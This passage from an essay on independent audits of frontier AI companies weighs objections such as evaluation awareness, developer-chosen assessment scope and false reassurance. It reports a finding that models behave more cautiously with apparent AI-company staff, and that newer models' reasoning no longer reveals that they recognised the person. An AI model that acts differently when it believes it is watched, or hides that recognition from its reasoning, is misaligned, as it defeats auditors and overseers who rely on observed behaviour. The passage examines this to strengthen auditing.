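A more worrying objection is that the methods can't keep up with the models. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who seems to be talking to them. They tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average. But older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the person, and newer models' reasoning no longer does, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he told Krywko.

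If a model can recognise an auditor, good behaviour during an audit is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't help anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both audit tests and samples of real use, and should say how little they can conclude about a model's intentions from either. Better auditing rules won't solve this problem, because the companies' own staff have it too.

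The objection mostly doesn't apply to compliance reviews. A reviewer can check whether Northfield finished its September exam without knowing whether the model was behaving naturally.

The Frontier Model Forum's own position is that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. This is hard to dispute, since a company's staff know its systems far better than a visitor does. However, the forum also describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths that the developers expect to be most informative. That suits a company that wants advice. It doesn't suit an audit, because a company with something to hide could decide that the awkward part of its work wasn't a good place to look. (The forum says that its report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance.)

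Finally, an audit could make people feel safer than they should. An independent auditor could find that a company's controls were operating as intended even if those controls were badly chosen, nobody had checked the scaling policy, and the audit didn't cover the company's most capable model. If all six companies announced such findings in 2027, many readers would think the models were safe. Legislators might conclude that they no longer needed a law, especially after Trump had praised the companies for policing themselves.

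The reply is that people will form opinions about these companies anyway, and a limited audit gives them more information than the companies' announcements do. I find this convincing only if the audit's limits are as easy to find as its conclusion. A one-page summary that began with what the auditor had not examined would do more to prevent the mistake than a caveat on page 90.
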